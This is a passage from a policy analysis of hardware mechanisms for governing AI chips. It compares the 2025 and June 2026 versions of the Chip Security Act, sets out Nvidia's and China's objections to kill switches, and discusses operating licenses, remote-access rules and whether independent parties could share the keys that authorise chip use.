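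Accidental shutdowns are harder to rule out, since the redundancy that makes attacks harder also adds parts that can fail. If each of 10,000 essential blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during its life, about 1% of chips would lose at least one block. Petrie expected that ordinary methods for making chips reliable would control this risk. With enclosures, a false alarm could destroy a working GPU. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, a company with 20,000 separately enclosed GPUs would lose about 20 a year. The enclosure could instead erase a key and wait for an inspector, but this would give an attacker more time.

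Chip companies also fear losing sales to competitors whose products have no lock. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggested that the US government reward secure chips with easier export approval, which would open more markets to them. That gives companies a reason to build the lock, but foreign customers would still prefer an unlocked chip if they could buy one that was nearly as good. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* guessed that the industry might tolerate a price increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances, or 5% if regulations required it.

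Whoever controls the keys could abuse them, for example by shutting down a rival's data center. CNAS replied that offline licensing does not imply a remote switch that someone can use at will, and that issuing licenses could require agreement among governments and companies. But refusing to renew a license has the same effect as a switch after a delay. Petrie and colleagues argued that a determined government could already control computing through cloud companies, and that a quorum of keyholders and a permanent basic rule set would limit the government more than existing methods do. Their argument depends on keyholders refusing improper orders, which no chip design can ensure.

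## Industry and legislative proposals from 2024 to 2026

The US Congress has focused more on where exported AI chips end up than on who approves their use. Its main proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require proof that advanced chips sold abroad have not been smuggled to countries such as China. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The act would put one government department in charge, and its June 2026 version does not direct that department to require a way to switch chips off.

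### From license checks to location checks

In January 2024, two American research organizations, CNAS and RAND, suggested building controls into exported chips. CNAS recommended that the White House set up a group of agencies to get such controls into all data-center AI chips subject to export rules. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) examined two designs. With offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless it received fresh operating licenses. With a "fixed set", a GPU could exchange data at high speed only with a small group of GPUs chosen in advance. A buyer could run finished models on that group but could not join thousands of GPUs into a supercomputer.

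RAND presented these limits as a way to sell more chips. A company could ship a GPU with a built-in limit to places where export rules would otherwise block the sale.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that agencies explore using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. This was an easier step for the government than requiring operating licenses, because an export license already names where a chip is supposed to go, and a location check only has to confirm that the chip is there. An operating license would need a new authority to decide who may keep using a chip after the sale, and on what grounds.

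### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a nearly identical bill, also titled the *Chip Security Act*, in the House later that month. The main difference was that the Senate version required the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, to coordinate its later studies with the Secretary of Defense.

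Suppose Nvidia received an export license for 5,000 GPUs bound for a data center in Malaysia. Under either bill, each GPU would need a way to verify its location before it left the country. Nvidia would have to report promptly to Commerce if it later obtained credible information that 500 of the GPUs had moved, that a different company was using them, or that someone had tampered with the location check. The GPUs would keep working. Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user.

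The bills had a second stage that went further. Within a year, Commerce would have to study additional mechanisms, including two that come close to what keyholders would need:

- Workload verification, meaning ways to check what a chip is computing.
- Ways to change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally. This could include a remote shutdown or a license check.

If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. The 2025 bills therefore left open the possibility that Commerce would go beyond location checks and require mechanisms that can stop a chip from working.

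The sponsors' main argument was about China. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, its chairman, Brian Mast, said that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, added that the bill would protect American jobs and industry. Both statements appear in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The bills also included an argument for exporters, much like RAND's, that if the government could detect smuggling, it could relax export rules and allow larger shipments to friendly countries.

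### How the June 2026 version differs

Huizenga said in March that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the Trump administration's technical advice. In late June he offered a much longer version as an amendment to the House's defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The longer version gives companies more ways to comply and Commerce more discretion.

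| Question | Bills of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the check have to show? | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern |
| Which methods count? | Location verification by any feasible technique | Inspections or inventories, company declarations, timing tests, or others that Commerce accepts |
| When does the requirement begin? | Within 180 days | Within one year |
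| Do companies have to report problems? | Yes | Only if Commerce includes this in its final rule |
| Can Commerce waive the requirement? | No waiver provided | Yes, under certain conditions |
| What happens if Commerce finds a stronger mechanism appropriate? | It has to require it | It may require it |
| Does Commerce study workload verification? | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Does the text limit kill switches? | No | It does not direct Commerce to require them |
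| Does it cover chips in the United States? | No, only exports and transfers abroad | No, and it states this explicitly |

The change in accepted methods matters most for chip design, because an operator could comply with the June version without using any security feature in the hardware. A timing test requires the chip to sign a message, but an inspector can check serial numbers against a list without the chip doing anything.

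The company declarations, which the amendment calls "attestations," require even less of the chip because they are statements by a company rather than signed reports from a GPU. For example, an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could periodically confirm that it still has all its chips, if Commerce had first determined that the company continuously controls, operates, repairs and disposes of them. This is a sensible way to catch a smuggler who buys chips through a shell company, but it requires trusting the operator, which multi-party control is meant to avoid.

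Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept yearly inventories from an American company in Germany and demand timing tests from a new reseller in Southeast Asia.

The table shows when each stage would fall if the president signed the law on January 1, 2027.

| Stage | Bills of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | None at this stage | July 30, 2027 |
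| Proposed rules | None required | September 28, 2027 |
| First requirement | June 30, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Deadline for requiring them | January 1, 2030 | January 1, 2031, if Commerce chooses to |

Commerce could act before these deadlines. The June version also calls for repeating the study of stronger mechanisms each year for three more years, so a requirement could come later than 2031. Under either version, chips already installed abroad would not need a check until someone resold them or moved them to another country.

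The 2025 bills required exporters to report suspicious information whenever they received it. Under the June amendment, Commerce may require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering. Commerce must allow a reasonable time to repair the mechanism or check again. This delay would help a data center whose timing tests fail because of a damaged undersea cable, but it would also give a smuggler time before anyone told the government.

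To waive the requirements, Commerce would have to find that they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security. It would also have to find that its other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips that fall outside the rules. For example, Gulf customers might start buying comparable Chinese accelerators because those had no location checks. Commerce would have to consult three other departments and send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver, but it would not need their consent.

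### What the kill-switch clause allows

The June version includes a clause stating that nothing in the text directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. Its two examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which makes a chip work only in an approved area. The clause almost certainly covers operating licenses too, because a chip stops working when its license expires, even though no one sends a command to stop it.

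Under the clause, officials and courts are not to read the law as an instruction to require kill switches, which is narrower than a ban. Another clause leaves Commerce's existing enforcement powers under export law unchanged. Commerce might therefore try to make a license check a condition of selling chips to a particular buyer, though Nvidia could argue in court that those powers do not allow this. Nvidia could also add a license check voluntarily.

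Under a similar clause, nothing in the amendment directs Commerce to require location checks that involve physical changes to a chip. This favors firmware and software, which manufacturers can add to existing products. The clause does not cover physical changes for other purposes, such as making a chip harder to open, so Commerce might consider them in its later studies.

The act's exemption for chips in the United States is its most serious limitation for multi-party control. If a company secretly trained a dangerous model on 20,000 GPUs in a Texas data center, the act would impose no requirements on it. The sponsors had no reason to cover this case because they were trying to prevent smuggling. But many of the largest training runs take place in the United States, and a scheme meant to restrain the most powerful developers would have to cover them.

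The June version also does not cover CPUs or network switch chips. This makes little difference for export enforcement, because smugglers mainly want GPUs. But keyholders who wanted to approve particular workloads would also need evidence from the host CPU, and this law would not entitle them to it.

Some parts of the act could still be useful to keyholders. Commerce could demand the information needed to keep an up-to-date record of who has each exported chip, which is much of what a registry of device keys would require. Timing tests would also push manufacturers to provide fast, reliable signing on each chip. Commerce would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the security mechanisms on a large scale. Anyone designing an operating license would need this kind of evidence, and very little of it is public for data-center GPUs.

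### The defense bill in December 2026

Attaching the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, greatly improves its chances of becoming law, because Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version of the defense bill on July 22, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). House and Senate leaders then had to agree on a single text.

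Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last holdout. He endorsed a set of chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott had approved attaching three bills and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them.

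| Bill | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Find out whether exported chips reach China anyway |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips |

As of December 4, negotiators had not published the final text, which both chambers must still pass and the president must sign. Faisal described the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring." That sounds more like the June 2026 version, which accepts inventories, than the 2025 bills, which required location verification. The description does not show whether the clauses on kill switches, hardware changes and American data centers will survive.

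Scott gave some of his reasons the same day, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before his committee. In his opening statement, Scott listed three ways around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in other countries, and remote access to chips in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

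The act has support from both parties. Faisal reported that Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, backed all three measures and wanted every exported chip tagged to show where it goes.

### Nvidia's objections and its later shift

In August 2025, Nvidia wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), the company argued that such features would give hackers a way in. It also rejected the idea that a secret backdoor could be safe in the right hands.

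Nvidia's strongest point is that a flaw in a shutdown mechanism could endanger every chip that has it. This objection is stronger against a secret access route than against a published license check, because keyholders could let outside experts examine the check before anyone relied on it, and a chip that accepts only signed licenses need not give the keyholders access to its data.

The August 2025 post also distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls, which it compared to the feature that helps people find a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence began as optional software of this kind, but in November 2026 Nvidia made it mandatory for all non-US neoclouds. Nvidia also announced a wider program to oversee how customers obtain, install and use its technology. According to Martin, the company also planned a new team for national security and global intelligence.

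Nvidia has therefore changed its position considerably on monitoring but not on shutdown. The monitoring service cannot stop a GPU, so requiring it does not contradict what the company wrote about kill switches. The requirement does weaken Nvidia's earlier emphasis on customers choosing the software for themselves.

Commercial pressure probably explains much of this shift. A company that can show regulators where its chips are may avoid stricter limits on selling them. Nvidia had previously fought such limits with some success. In 2025, with White House support, it lobbied Congress to remove a related proposal, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing his bill and now appeared to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

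Some changes in the June 2026 text would also suit the wider industry. The text exempts factories that make chips designed by other companies, so the duty would fall on Nvidia rather than its manufacturer, TSMC. It also directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing stronger mechanisms.

### China's objection to American tracking

China's government raised nearly the opposite concern. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20, a less powerful GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published its post on kill switches a few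 days later.

The regulator's announcement included no technical evidence of a backdoor, but its suspicion was understandable. Two bills before Congress would have required location checks on exported chips and a study of ways to modify some of them after the sale. A Chinese buyer also cannot read Nvidia's firmware or stop Nvidia from signing a new version.

This episode shows how foreign buyers might react to operating licenses if only the US government signed them. A Chinese data center would need a rival government's permission every week, and China would have good reason to speed up work on its own chips. Giving China one of three keys would partly address this, because if any two keyholders could approve a license, the United States could not shut down the data center alone.

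It would not address the concern about firmware, since the US government might be able to order Nvidia to sign an update that changed the rules. China would probably want a veto over firmware too, and the United States would want the same protection on any Chinese chips in the scheme.

### Foster's plan for operating licenses

In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent them from starting up if they lacked a proper license under the export rules. Foster, a physicist who designed computer chips before entering politics, has said that Nvidia described tracking as feasible.

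Foster supported the House version of the Chip Security Act, which included the first part of this plan. The second part would have required a license to operate an advanced GPU. If the GPU checked that license itself, Commerce could disable a smuggled GPU by refusing to renew the license.

Commerce would be the only keyholder in such a scheme, but a firmware design like Petrie's would need only a small change to check several keyholders' signatures. A lawmaker who wanted multi-party control could therefore start from Foster's plan and mainly change who signs.

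The political difficulty is greater. Foster's plan could appeal to members of Congress who want to keep American chips away from China, since the US government would hold the key. If the government shared that power with an international agency, the agency could block a sale the government wanted or help approve one the government opposed. A shared scheme that applied only to foreign users would also be hard to justify, because the keyholders would have no say over the American companies that have the most computing power.

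Foster's plan and the June 2026 amendment have conflicting aims. The amendment would not stop Congress from passing a separate law on operating licenses, but supporters of such a law would have to persuade colleagues who had just chosen not to direct Commerce to require kill switches.

### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

Location checks do not detect a Chinese company renting GPUs in Malaysia over the internet. The June amendment calls for Commerce to look for ways to detect both illegal access and diversion, but its requirement covers only diversion.

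A separate Commerce Department rule on remote use, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Martin reported that the rule is aimed at Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that Nvidia plans to apply it worldwide. The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies.

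A license under this rule is a legal permission for a company, and the GPU does not check for it. If a cloud company in Singapore rented 2,000 GPUs to a Chinese developer through a front company, the GPUs would run normally until someone discovered the arrangement. Commerce would have to rely on contracts, payment records and whatever the cloud company knew about its customers.

Even so, such a rule can have large effects. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. A government can restrict access to computing considerably through the companies that sell it, without new hardware, as long as those companies fear the penalties. This works much less well against a developer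 that owns its data centers, or against the government that enforces the rule.

### Who would hold the authority

The Chip Security Act, the remote-access rule and Foster's plan all serve one government's export controls, and none divides authority among independent keyholders.

Under the June version of the Chip Security Act, the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy before setting the main requirement. But those three have no veto, and all four secretaries answer to the same president, so objections from the three would not stop a president who wanted to exempt a favored company.

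The AI Overwatch Act comes closer to requiring a second approval. Besides its temporary ban, it would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for certain other chip sales, according to Faisal. Congress is more independent of the president than a cabinet secretary is, especially when the opposing party controls it. But a sale would go ahead if Congress did nothing, whereas under multi-party authorization, a chip that needs two signatures stays off until it has both. And once 20,000 GPUs are running in another country, neither Congress nor the president can stop them by withholding approval.

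A law for multi-party control would have to name the keyholders, state how many must agree, and apply to chips at home as well as abroad. It would also have to restrict the government that passed it, for example by making it illegal to order Nvidia to sign firmware without the other keyholders' consent. A later Congress could repeal that protection, so foreign keyholders would probably want the rule built into the hardware too.
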